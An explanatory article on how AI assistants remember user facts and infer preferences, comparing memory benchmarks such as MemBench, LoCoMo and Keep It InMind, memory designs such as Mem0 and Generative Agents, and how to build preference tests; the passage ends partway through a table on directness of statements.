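# Factual and reflective memory in AI assistants: testing recall of stated facts and inference of preferences

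## Recalling a stated fact and inferring a preference

Researchers test two kinds of memory in AI assistants, which are chat programs such as ChatGPT that may talk with the same person over weeks or months. Factual memory is the recall of something the user said, such as a date or a relative's job. Reflective memory is the inference of something the user never said but several remarks support, most often a general preference. *MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines both in one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that lets researchers compare systems. Two of its sample dialogues show the difference.

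In one example, the user mentions a sister named Amelia Brooks and, in a separate message, gives the sister's birthday as December 11th. The assistant then has to give Amelia Brooks's birthday, 12/11.

In the other, the user praises prosciutto and melon, salted maple ice cream, pecan praline, salted butter toffee and salted peanut butter cookies over five messages. The user then asks which flavour they might prefer, based on those dishes. The answer is "Sweet and Salty".

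Tan and colleagues define factual memory as the lower level, which covers information the user gives explicitly, and reflective memory as the higher level, which covers what the user's words imply. For example, they class a liking for specific dishes as factual and a taste in food as reflective. A preference can therefore belong to either level. If a user says "I love pecan praline", that is a stated fact, just as a birthday is, and an assistant that repeats it back has inferred nothing. Moods also count as reflective when several messages within a short time convey how the user feels.

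The food dialogue is a weaker test of inference than it appears. The user's first message praises a sweet and savoury combination, and when discussing the toffee they mention "that perfect blend of sweet and salty", which is almost word for word the answer. An assistant could answer correctly by finding that one sentence and copying from it. A reflective question tests inference only if no single statement reveals the answer, which depends on how carefully the statements are worded.

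### Why joining two facts is still recall

Answering the birthday question requires combining two messages, one that links the name to the sister and one that links the sister to the date. Researchers call such a question multi-hop. Tan and colleagues class it as factual, even though, like the food question, it requires the assistant to put scattered remarks together.

The birthday answer is more certain than the flavour answer, for a reason that has little to do with how many messages are involved. If Amelia Brooks is the sister and the sister's birthday is December 11th, then Amelia Brooks's birthday must be December 11th. But someone could sincerely praise all five dishes without liking sweet and salty things in general. Four of the five are sweets, so they may just like dessert, and the salt may be incidental. A sixth message praising plain honey cake would weaken the conclusion without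 contradicting anything the user had said. Philosophers would call the birthday answer a deduction and the flavour answer an induction.

The distinction between recall and inference is less clear when the assistant has to do more with the facts than join them. In one MemBench question, a niece is 28, an uncle is 27, and the assistant must say who is older. In another, the user says where each of eight relatives and colleagues is from, and the assistant must count how many live in Philadelphia. In a third type, called post-processing, the user says that a subordinate collects antiques, and the correct option describes the hobby as gathering historical items and appreciating their value. MemBench classifies all three as factual memory. The user never said "two people" or "the niece is older", but the answers follow from what they did say, by arithmetic or by knowing what an antique is.

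The answer to a factual question is supposed to follow from what the user said, but the counting question is a bad example. The user says where people are *from*, while the question is about where they *live*, and the marked answer of two includes the user's boss. MemBench's profile of the boss lists Philadelphia as his hometown and Boston as his place of work. The answer key for this "factual" question therefore contains a small inference that the user's words do not support and that is quite possibly false.

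Summaries are even harder to classify, because software that condenses old conversations can move from recall to inference without any visible sign. A summary that lists the dishes someone praised is recall, but one that reads "likes sweet and salty food" is a conclusion. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives an example from office work: a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the record becomes "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". That preference is a very reasonable guess based on three facts. Du borrows terms from psychology to describe the change as episodic memory (what happened on an occasion) turning into semantic memory (what is generally so).

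Some researchers would prefer to keep inference out of memory tests altogether. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) makes this argument against LoCoMo, a widely used 2024 benchmark of long conversations, and LongMemEval, also from 2024. One LoCoMo question is about a person's financial status, but the remark that supposedly supports the answer doesn't mention wealth or income. If a system answers incorrectly, the score doesn't show whether it lost the remark or kept it and reasoned badly. A system that stores information poorly but has a capable model may outscore others. The paper also cites an estimate that about 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer labels are wrong.

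The complaint is valid when a benchmark combines factual and reflective questions in one score. The proposed remedy, using questions that need little or no reasoning, would measure factual memory cleanly but leave reflective memory unmeasured. Tan and colleagues answer most of the objection by keeping both kinds of question and scoring them separately. However, their factual category still includes counting and comparing, and in their results the counting questions were much harder than the single-fact ones.

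### What the assistant has to work with

Each of these assistants uses a language model (often called a "large language model", or LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text that replies by continuing the text it receives. The model keeps nothing about the user from one reply to the next. Users rarely notice this within a conversation, because the software feeds the earlier messages back in each time. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

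A conversation that outgrows the window loses its oldest parts. A new conversation starts empty. In either case the sister's birthday is gone unless something outside the model saved it and puts it back at the right moment, and that something is the memory system. Du's illustration of life without one is a debugging assistant that, on Monday morning, retries the very fix that crashed the build on Friday. (Memory in this sense has nothing to do with what a model picked up in training, such as the capital of France.)

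To test memory across sessions, or separate sittings with an assistant, researchers state a fact in one session and ask about it in another, with plenty of unrelated talk in between. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has one version with around 115,000 tokens of history per question, or roughly 50 sessions, and a longer version with 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. A larger context window helps, but only partly. Du points out that models recall details from the middle of a long text less reliably than details near its beginning or end.

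MemBench tests assistants in two settings, using only multiple-choice questions based on invented user profiles. In the participation setting, the assistant replies to the user and must also remember its own replies. For example, one question is which films it recommended earlier, and the answer is *Return of the Jedi* and *Jurassic Park*. In the observation setting, the assistant records a series of user messages without responding, as it would if it were taking notes for somebody.

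Tan and colleagues test both participation and observation because in a live conversation the other parts of an assistant, such as its reasoning, affect what ends up in memory, while an observer that takes no action has no such influence. They wanted to test memory alone, so they fixed the assistant's replies in advance even in the participation setting. That makes the comparison between systems fair, but it also limits the participation, since the system under test writes none of the replies. It receives a transcript with two speakers, while the observer's transcript has one. A real assistant unsure about the toffee and the praline could ask whether the user likes salty desserts, but no system can do that here.

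### Where the distinction came from

Tan and colleagues distinguish factual from reflective memory in response to earlier benchmarks. They compare MemBench with three of these, PerLTQA, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and classify them all as testing only factual memory, and only in the participation setting.

That is a little harsh on LongMemEval, in which Wu and colleagues test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, updating what has changed, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information. One of the seven question types is about preferences, and checks whether the assistant uses what it learned about the user to personalise its reply. The simulated users also reveal things in passing. For example, a user who has bought a car asks for help with car insurance instead of announcing the purchase. Still, the preference in each preference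 question comes from a single session, and the assistant is graded on using it. The assistant does not have to infer a general taste from examples such as five dishes.

A year after MemBench, *Connecting the Dots* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same two terms and made the same complaint, that existing benchmarks test only factual memory. It cites MemBench but groups it with benchmarks about storing and updating information, and doesn't mention its reflective questions. Its own definition of reflective memory is much wider, with eight dimensions. One is a recurring habit, such as shifting blame, which a careless reader might mistake for taking responsibility because the word "apologized" appears in the conversations. Another is an unspoken boundary, such as a subject someone repeatedly avoids. Three of the eight draw on photographs that people shared. These dimensions cover far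 more of what a perceptive friend would notice than preferences about flavours do, and they also make the right answer much more a matter of judgment.

Papers do not yet agree on terms for this distinction. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) draws nearly the same one, between explicit preferences, which the user states directly, and implicit ones, which the system has to infer from cues, such as a user saying that the salad fits their dietary needs and the other dishes don't. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists "User Facts & Preferences" and "Implicit Inference and Connection" as separate abilities, which groups preferences in general with facts. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, use "reflection" to mean checking and correcting stored records, and reserve "experience" for general patterns drawn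 from many of them.

The idea of inferring preferences from stated facts is much older than language models. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Rich saw that asking readers about themselves might take too many questions, and that people may not know the answers or may not want to give them. So a system has to infer a good deal from the few facts a person states.

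Grundy inferred preferences from stereotypes, which were bundles of traits that one clue could trigger. In Rich's sample session, a reader describes himself in a dozen or so words, one of which is "jewish". From that word the program infers, among other things, an interest in religious questions, and it recommends a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He turns it down, and after a few questions the program learns that he has no interest in the relationship of man to God. Grundy went from one word to the supposed traits of a group, whereas MemBench's food question requires inferring a person's trait from several of that person's own statements. Both kinds of inference carry a similar risk of error. To allow for this, Rich gave every entry in Grundy's model of a reader a confidence rating from 0 to 1000 and a note of the reasons behind it. Rich (1983) argues in *Users are individuals*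 that most of what an inferred model contains will be guesses, so the system needs to represent how sure it is of each one. A multiple-choice question about flavour gives the system no way to express that confidence.

Rich also separated two distinctions that the term "reflective" combines. The first is whether information comes from the user's own account or from the system's reading of their behaviour, and the second is whether it is specific and short-lived or general and lasting. A taste inferred from dishes is reflective on both counts, because it is inferred and general. If a user writes "I like sweet and salty food", the preference is also general, but MemBench's definition makes it factual because the user stated it.

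Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory from inference by origin alone. They use "memory" for information the user entered, whether the system stores it verbatim or in paraphrase, and "inference" for conclusions the user did not directly state. In their example, Alice asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not mentioned her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, but from this one message a language model can make plausible, and possibly quite specific, guesses about all three. The paper describes a first hop that extracts stated facts from messages and a second hop that draws conclusions from those facts. MemBench uses "hop" differently, and a two-hop question there can involve no guesswork. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues point to a similar split in the general user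 model (GUM), an earlier design that separates observations, which are factual records, from propositions, which are inferences with a confidence attached.

On this usage, the five dishes are memory and "Sweet and Salty" is an inference, so reflective memory is hardly memory at all. Monteiro and colleagues insist on the distinction because they study what ChatGPT users find acceptable, and people may be content for a system to keep what they told it but feel differently about what it concluded. A system can save its conclusions too, however. Once it stores "prefers sweet and salty food" alongside a sister's birthday, the two entries look alike unless it also records where each one came from. The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built for their study does this by linking every inference to the messages behind it.

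## How assistants store facts and form preferences

A language model has to infer the answer "sweet and salty" from the five remarks about dishes. A memory system can have the model do this when the remarks arrive and store the conclusion, or it can store the remarks and have the model draw the conclusion when the user asks. Many systems do some of both. The choice affects how long the user waits, what the system can correct later and how much a tester can learn from a wrong answer.

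### Keeping or searching the transcript

The simplest design stores the whole conversation and gives all of it to the model with each new question. If the user has mentioned prosciutto and melon, ice cream, praline, toffee and cookies, the model infers the user's taste from those mentions when it answers. It doesn't store the inference, so it has to repeat it for the next question about food.

That work is slow. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, timed it on LoCoMo conversations, which average about 26,000 tokens. With the full conversation in context, GPT-4o-mini took a median of 9.9 seconds to answer, and the slowest 5% of answers took over 17 seconds. Mem0, the authors' own commercial product, had a median of 0.7 seconds. But the full history still gave the best answers. A second model, acting as judge, accepted 72.9% of them, against 66.9% for Mem0. (The questions were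 open-ended, so guessing would earn very little.)

Retrieval reduces how much the reader model has to read. A small model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way, finds the stored messages with the closest embeddings, and passes the top few to the reader model. Tan and colleagues measured only about 0.06 seconds to store a message and 0.04 seconds to search. The reader model still makes the inference at question time, but only from the messages it receives.

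For the flavour question, the toffee message would probably rank high because it contains the words "sweet and salty". The message that introduces pecan praline mentions flavour only in the ice cream's name. If the user has also spent months asking for dinner recipes, some of those requests may push the praline message out of the top five. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* points out that this kind of retrieval scores every fragment separately, so the ranking can't take into account that the five dishes support each other.

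### Extracting short facts

Mem0 stores short facts instead of messages. After each exchange, it gives a language model the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and asks for facts worth keeping. For each candidate fact, it finds the ten most similar memories already in the store. The model compares them with the candidate and picks one of four operations:

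- ADD creates a new memory.
- UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

The first remark about a dish would probably lead to an ADD, such as "likes prosciutto and melon". The second repeats this and mentions salted maple ice cream, so the model might pick NOOP for the melon and ADD or UPDATE for the ice cream. After all five remarks, the store might hold five short entries or one long list. Either way, it contains only dishes, and the reader has to infer the general taste later.

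However, these rules allow the extracting model to write "likes sweet and salty food" after the fifth dish. Extraction can also unintentionally make a test harder. If the model shortens the toffee remark to "likes salted butter toffee", it drops the phrase that revealed the answer, so the test would measure inference better in Mem0 than in a system that kept the transcript.

Chhikara and colleagues found that Mem0's store averaged 7,000 tokens per conversation, and that the model answering questions needed only about 1,800 tokens of memory per question. This shifts computation to the writing stage, where a model has to run after every exchange, even if the stored facts are never used. Mem0's DELETE operation also destroys evidence. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph, with people and things as nodes and relationships as links, and marks outdated links as invalid instead of removing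 them. It takes about twice the space.

### Reflecting from time to time

*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced an influential way to form conclusions when memories are stored. The method was built for characters in a simulated town, not for users, and ran on the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT. Everything a character sees or does goes into a list called the memory stream. The language model rates the importance of each record from 1 to 10 as it is added. For example, it rated cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

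When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the system reflects. This happened two or three times per simulated day. The model reads the latest 100 records and names the three most salient questions they could answer, such as what a character is passionate about. The system then searches the stream for each question. It ranks the memories by adding three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1:

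- Recency is how lately the system last used the memory. It falls by 0.5% per hour before scaling.
- Importance is the rating from 1 to 10.
- Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the question.

The model writes five insights from the memories it finds and cites the supporting records by number. For example, it concluded that a character called Klaus Mueller is devoted to his research, and cited four records. The insights go back into the stream, where later reflections can build on them. Without reflection, Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but barely knew, but with reflection he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

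The five dish remarks alone would not trigger a reflection. If each rated a 2, they would total 10, and it would take 76 such remarks to pass 150. Other events in a fuller history would trigger a reflection sooner, but one of the three questions would still have to be about food. If one was, the stream might gain the record "the user enjoys sweet and salty food (because of 1, 2, 4, 5)". That record closely resembles the flavour question, so retrieval would find it easily.

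Writing to memory is slow here. In Tan and colleagues' version, which used the Qwen2.5-7B model, storing one message took about six seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as in plain retrieval. A mistaken insight can also do lasting damage, because the system retrieves it alongside real observations. Du warns that one bad write can pollute a store for many steps afterwards.

*Memory Beyond Recall* (2026) describes a system that takes storage-time inference further. It groups similar facts, calls a model once per group to describe the pattern, and links each pattern to the facts behind it. If a later search matches only the fact about toffee, the system follows the link and also returns the taste inferred from the group, without calling a model during the search. However, it can't return a pattern that it didn't form in advance.

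### Rewriting a profile

A profile is a single document about the user. A model rewrites it after each session, and the reader sees it in full every time. After the first session it might list the melon and the ice cream. A few rewrites later it might read "likes sweet and salty snacks, e.g. toffee", and eventually just "likes sweet and salty snacks". If each rewrite starts from the previous version, a dish that drops out doesn't come back.

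Du calls this loss summarisation drift and gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which appears once, on the first day, and disappears by about the third round of summarising. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measured a similar loss over ten long software-development sessions, where only 36.8% of the knowledge remained after three rounds. General knowledge survived best, and more of the facts about particular projects were lost. Coding sessions are quite different from chats about food, but if user profiles lose detail in the same way, they will tend to keep a user's inferred taste and lose the dishes it was inferred from. Nobody could then check whether the inference was good.

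*HabitusMem* (2026) avoids this by keeping the raw log and writing a new profile for each request. Each line of the profile contains a claim, its evidence, the context in which it applies and its status. If the user later praises a plain honey cake, the model infers the user's taste again from the original remarks instead of relying on its earlier conclusion. But the model has to reread a long log whenever the history or the request changes, and the log may not fit in its context window. On one benchmark, *HabitusMem* keeps only the beginning of each history, so a taste that appears late never reaches the model that writes the profile. *QUMem* (2026) also waits for the question, then uses one model step to identify what information about the user is needed, another to plan the search and a third to infer the user's current state.

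| Design | When the model infers the taste | What a tester can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | When the user asks | The transcript and the answer |
| Retrieval | When the user asks | Which messages reached the reader |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Usually when the user asks, sometimes when storing | The stored facts, the operation behind each one, and which facts reached the reader |
| Reflection (*Generative Agents*) | When storing, after a trigger | Each conclusion and the records it cites |
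| Rewritten profile | When storing, at each rewrite | Every saved version of the profile |
| Profile written per request (*HabitusMem*) | When the user asks | Each claim with its evidence, context and status |

With full history, a tester who gets a wrong answer can do little except remove remarks one at a time and ask again. With a stored conclusion, the tester can open the profile after the third dish and check whether the model has already inferred a preference, without asking the flavour question. Cited evidence is better still, because a person can judge whether the cited remarks support the claim. However, the records the model cites may not be the ones that influenced it.

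Some newer designs don't keep readable records. The system in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* compresses a user's history into 16 vectors (lists of numbers) and places them before the question. Its developers trained the model to reconstruct the supporting text from those vectors, partly to stop it from ignoring them. A tester could read the reconstruction, but the model generates it, so it may be wrong.

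### Why similar messages can be the wrong ones

Most of these designs use similarity of meaning at some point to find relevant memories, but a question is often worded very differently from the evidence needed to answer it. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the answer depends on a crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, collected cases from four benchmarks. In one, a user asks what jacket to buy for winter. A standard embedding model ranked "Got any philosophical advice?" as the most similar earlier message, but the useful one was the user's statement that they wear only vegan, cruelty-free clothes. In another case, the question is about where a person works, and the person is identified only by their hobby, fitness. The search returned a message about a cousin's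 love of fitness, but the company's name was in a different message about the same cousin.

Qin and colleagues propose ranking messages by how much they help the model reach the right answer. For a question, a correct answer and one earlier statement, the score is:

log p(answer | question, statement) − log p(answer | question)

The first term is the log of the probability that a language model gives the correct answer after reading the question and the statement. The second is the log of that probability when the model reads only the question. In an invented example, the model gives "sweet and salty" a probability of 0.10 from the question alone. Adding the toffee remark raises it to 0.60, so the toffee remark scores log(0.60/0.10), or about 1.79 using natural logarithms. Adding the statement about peanut butter cookies instead raises it to 0.15, for a score of 0.41. The statement about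 the sister's birthday leaves it at 0.10 and scores 0. A remark praising plain honey cake lowers it to 0.05 and scores −0.69.

The paper calls this score a log Bayes factor. Statisticians usually define a Bayes factor as a change in odds. For the toffee, that would be 13.5 rather than 6, but both versions rise and fall together in this example.

The method has two weaknesses for reflective memory. It scores each statement alone, so it can reject several dishes that would be convincing together. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would keep only the toffee in the example. It also favours remarks that give the answer away. In a MemBench question about film preferences, the embedding model picked a message naming two films the user loved, *The Empire Strikes Back* and *A Room with a View*. Qin and colleagues count that as a failure, and prefer a message that praises a film's "romance". But MemBench's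 designers wrote the messages naming films as the evidence, and added the chat about each film's content to make the conversation flow. The Bayes-factor method found the sentence that contains the answer, which is useful in an assistant but is a weak test of inference.

An assistant in use doesn't have the correct answer, so it can't calculate the score. Qin and colleagues instead use log p(question | statement) − log p(question), which measures how much the statement raises the question's log probability under the model. They use this measure to narrow the history to 10 or 20 messages. A model trained on the original scores then selects up to five of these messages or classifies the question as needing no memory.

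Using a trained Qwen3.5-9B model, the full system averaged 84.94% on four benchmarks with four answer options each, where guessing would score 25%. The best competing memory system averaged 65.64% with a reader built on the same model. Better retrieval probably explains less than half of the gap, because Qin and colleagues also trained their reader on examples from the same four benchmarks, while the competitors used an untrained one. When the researchers selected evidence with the true Bayes factor, which is calculated using the correct answer, and gave it to an untrained reader, the average was only 66.09%. They attribute much of the gap to training the reader and the selector together.

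A fairer comparison keeps the training and changes only how the researchers label useful evidence. Replacing the Bayes factor labels with labels based on similarity lowered the average by 2.4 points, to 82.55%. On MemBench's reflective questions, the drop was 8.8 points, or about 17 of 194 questions. The Bayes factor seems to help with inferred preferences, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

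### When a stored fact never reaches the model

A user mentions a tree-nut allergy in one message and asks for a macaron recipe in another. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the two messages have no words or topic in common. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) presents 125 such tasks. Most are based on public sources such as drug labels and workplace safety rules, and experts checked all 125. Other examples include a cat owner who asks about lilies, many of which are toxic to cats, and a user on a halal diet who asks about medicine in capsules, which may contain animal gelatin.

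For each task, the researchers placed the fact in the middle of a 47-session conversation and continued with 38 more sessions. They then asked for the fact directly and, separately, made a request that the fact should affect. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers.

| What the model had to work with | Direct question | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| Six memory systems, including Mem0 | 76.0–100% | 3.2–14.4% |
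| Best plain retrieval from the raw messages | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| A 200-line profile, always visible | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| The fact placed next to the request | Not tested | 84.0% |

The systems had stored the facts, and the model knew enough to use them. Usually, the search failed to find the fact because nothing in the request matched it. For example, if a request mentions lilies, the system has to search for something like "does the user keep a cat?" to find the stored fact that the user has one. It will only run that search if it has already connected lilies with danger to cats. More searching made little difference. One system could run up to 15 rounds of searching and reading, but it used the fact in at most 7.2% of tasks.

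Li and colleagues started with 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 because the fact looked too similar to the request. The benchmark therefore contains the cases in which retrieval should do worst, and the 14.4% is not an estimate of how often assistants fail in everyday use. The judging was also lenient. An expert checked 100 of the indirect-request verdicts and found 15 wrong, and in all 15 the judge model had given credit it shouldn't have. A cautious answer can also get credit by luck, since many macaron recipes warn about nuts anyway. When the judge looked only at the answers, one plain retrieval set-up passed 21.6% of tasks, although the fact had reached the reader in just 0.8%. A reasonable estimate is therefore that general caution alone passes about a fifth of tasks under that scoring. With the fact next to the request, the same scoring gave 85.6%, more than 60 points higher.

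The profile's 68.8% is harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini maintained it, while most of the competing systems used the older GPT-4o-mini to build their memories, so part of the advantage may come from using a better model. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, also keeps a profile in context but scored only 14.4%, because the important fact rarely got into the profile. A 200-line profile will also fill up over the years. Li and colleagues add that showing the model everything about a user on every turn exposes more private information than retrieving a few facts, and they don't recommend the profile as a product.

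InMind tests stated facts, but the same problem applies to inferred tastes. A user who asks what to pack for a long train journey hasn't mentioned flavours, so the stored record "likes sweet and salty food" may be as hard to find from that request as the record of the toffee itself. If the preference is inferred early, the model doesn't have to infer it when answering, but the system still has to retrieve it.

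### What ChatGPT stores

ChatGPT combines a list of facts, called saved memories, with conclusions it draws in the background. The list came first. In a June 2026 announcement, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT used to add to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". If a user praised five snacks in passing, ChatGPT might have saved nothing. Saved memories also went out of date.

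In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, in which ChatGPT reviews past chats in the background and curates memories without being asked. A new version in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that this version went first to paying Plus and Pro users in the United States, with free users due to follow within weeks. In OpenAI's own tests, as reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Preference adherence, meaning how well replies follow what the user likes, rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

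Users can control the two kinds of memory separately. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes one setting for details that the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember and another for information from past chats. In its example of the second, a user who once said they like Thai food later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats, and recommends saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind.

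ChatGPT also shows users a summary of what it remembers. AI Toolbox, a software vendor that checked OpenAI's help pages on September 27, 2026, says users can read and correct the summary and look at the sources under a personalised reply, although some accounts lack some of these controls. The summary may not include everything ChatGPT's memory can draw on, so a tester who finds no mention of sweet and salty food in it can't conclude that ChatGPT hasn't inferred the taste, or that it no longer stores the dishes.

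Resetting ChatGPT between tests takes some care for the same reason. According to OpenAI's Memory FAQ, users who want to remove a piece of information should check the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting the chat about toffee may leave behind a memory saved from it, and deletions can take time to have an effect. For a single comparison, it is easier to use a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting, which uses no existing memories. Asking the flavour question there shows what ChatGPT would guess about a stranger.

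## Setting the true preference and writing the statements that reveal it

To score the flavour question, a tester has to know the right answer in advance. The right answer to a question about a sister's birthday is the date the user gave. When the user never states a taste, the tester has to choose one first and then write remarks from which a careful reader would infer it. If the remarks suggest a different taste, the test penalises the assistants that reason well. Tan and colleagues used software to generate about 4,500 preference questions for MemBench, and the lists behind those questions make this mistake easy to make.

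### From a profile to a dated conversation

Tan and colleagues begin by making 500 graphs, each of which links an invented user to relatives, colleagues, events, places and possessions. The method builds on an earlier generator called MemSim. One user, James Smith, is a 30-year-old police officer in Boston who goes climbing. His graph includes a brother who works as an electrician, a climbing fair in Miami, and a laundry detergent with James's review of it. These details provide the answers to factual questions.

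The general preferences come from real ratings in three public datasets: MovieLens for films, a collection of recipes for food, and Goodreads for books. Tan and colleagues recorded each person's preference as the most frequent category among the items that person liked. Where the data had no categories, GPT-4o-mini supplied one. For food, it read a list of dishes someone liked and picked one of 23 tastes.

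They then assigned these preferences to the invented users, at random or by matching people on shared attributes. James Smith, for example, got a preference for humorous books and "Umami and Sweet" food. The advantage of random assignment is that a model can't guess a police officer's favourite food from his job.

A dictionary connects each preference to specific items. Tan and colleagues compiled it partly from the datasets' own categories and partly with language models. The items under "Sweet" include baklava, custard, pecan pie and Rice Krispies. The generator takes several items from the list for the user's preference and puts each one in a message, such as "I like the movie Star Wars". It doesn't use the ratings that produced the preference, so a user's five favourite dishes may be a combination that no real person ever liked.

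The statements are mixed in with other conversation. Chat about a film's content separates the messages that name films, and dialogues about the user's other details come before and after them. The evidence is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a session, so a system can't do well by reading only the beginning or the end. For a harder version, Tan and colleagues insert sessions made from news items until the tests average over 100,000 tokens, making sure that the news doesn't contradict any fact in the test. Every message has a timestamp, and the gap is typically a minute between messages in the same session and a day between sessions.

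But news is easy to tell apart from a remark about toffee. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) uses filler conversations that reveal roughly 50 to 70 other preferences of the same user, which are harder to ignore. A search for what the user likes to eat may then return several true remarks about the user, most of them useless for the question.

### When the statements point to another answer

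James Smith is an invented user, so the preferences in his profile are correct by definition. Any mistake GPT-4o-mini made about the taste of the real person whose ratings it read would affect the test only if the label had to describe a real person's behaviour. A mistake in the dictionary does matter, because it gives the invented user the wrong things to say.

The "Action" list contains *Die Hard* and *Speed*, but also *Titanic*, *The Godfather*, *The African Queen* and *Cyrano de Bergerac*, probably because MovieLens gives many films more than one genre. If the generator has an action fan praise *Titanic*, *The African Queen* and *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a sensible reader would conclude that this user likes love stories. If "Romance" is one of the options, an assistant that picks it gets no credit, even though it is the best available inference.

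James Smith's own profile lists comedy, romance, action, drama and thriller as his favourite film genres. If a question about him counts "Action" as correct and "Drama" as wrong, it has two correct answers.

The taste labels also overlap. Eight of the 23 contain the word "Sweet", including "Sweet", "Creamy and Sweet", "Bitter and Sweet" and "Sweet and Salty". Custard is listed under "Sweet" but suits "Creamy and Sweet" at least as well, and brownies could be "Bitter and Sweet". In the dialogue about the five dishes, the marked answer is "Sweet and Salty", but all five dishes are sweet and pecan praline isn't obviously salty, so "Sweet" fits slightly better. An assistant could lose a mark over this if "Sweet" were one of the wrong options, because the choice would then be a matter of opinion, but not if the wrong options were "Bitter", "Numbing" and "Sour and Spicy".

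One way to catch these cases is to show someone only the statements and see which answer they choose. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for their RealPref test in *Towards Natural Personalization*. In what they call the Easy Test, people answered 200 questions after reading just the relevant conversation, and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the full set. Both were highly accurate. The people were graduate students who had contributed to the project, so they may have shared its assumptions, but this kind of check would still catch the *Titanic* fan's case because even they would choose "Romance".

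Guo and colleagues also ran a Blind Test, in which the model saw the options without the conversation. It scored higher than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. They suspect that the right option often stood out. For a user who finds gym routines dull, the right option was community dancing, and the other three were a gym class, a structured home workout and a weightlifting schedule.

### How many statements are enough

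Suppose a user has one of three equally likely tastes: sweet and salty, sour, or spicy. Assume that in any one conversation, a person who prefers sweet and salty food mentions such a dish with probability 0.6, and a person with either of the other tastes mentions one with probability 0.2. The user mentions salted caramel. The probability that they prefer sweet and salty food is now

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.60

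The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. After *n* independent mentions, the formula becomes

0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 2 × 0.2ⁿ)

This gives 0.82 after two mentions and 0.93 after three. The first mention raises the probability the most, from 0.33 to 0.60, and each later one adds less.

"Independent" means that, once we know the user's taste, one mention doesn't make the next any more likely. The mentions aren't independent if all three dishes come from one dinner, because a user describing what a friend cooked will probably list the whole menu, whatever their own taste. If the second and third dishes are certain to follow the first, they add no information and the probability stays at 0.60. A tester should therefore count separate occasions. Repetition can also lead to overcounting. Most messages in the MemBench dialogue repeat the dish from the message before, so the five dishes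 get nine mentions.

The number of statements needed also depends on how well each one distinguishes between tastes. If people who prefer sweet and salty food mention it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, it takes five mentions to raise the probability of that preference above 0.9. More statements are also needed when there are more possible tastes. With 23 equally likely tastes and the original probabilities, three mentions raise it to only 0.55, and five raise it to 0.92.

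That last figure assumes that the other 22 tastes make the dish equally unlikely, which isn't true when labels overlap. People who simply like sweet things may mention salted caramel just as often as people who like sweet and salty things. If so, each such dish the user mentions makes both explanations more likely, and neither can reach a probability above 0.5 no matter how many the user mentions.

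When the dictionary is wrong, more evidence makes an assistant that reasons well more likely to be marked wrong. Suppose romance fans mention films like *Titanic* with probability 0.6, and action and comedy fans do so with probability 0.2. After three such films, an assistant that reasons perfectly will give romance a probability of 0.93 and action 0.03. If the answer key lists "Action", a fourth such film will make the assistant more confident in romance, which will be marked wrong.

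MemBench's evidence is also unusually consistent, because the generator takes all of a user's dishes from one list. A real person who loves sweet and salty snacks will sometimes praise a curry. If people who prefer spicy food mention curry with probability 0.6 and others mention it with probability 0.2, one mention of curry lowers the probability of "sweet and salty" from 0.93 to 0.87. MemBench doesn't test whether an assistant can weigh conflicting remarks like these.

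### Choosing how direct to be

After choosing a preference, a tester can have the user state it or only hint at it. Feng and colleagues define three levels of directness. The examples here all concern a user who dislikes noise.

| Type of statement | How it reveals the preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The user states the preference, and it is the main topic. | "I really can't stand noisy places." |
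| Incidental | A detail in a request about something else reveals it. | The user asks for help with a message to a friend: "Could we get the back room again? I couldn't hear a word out front." |
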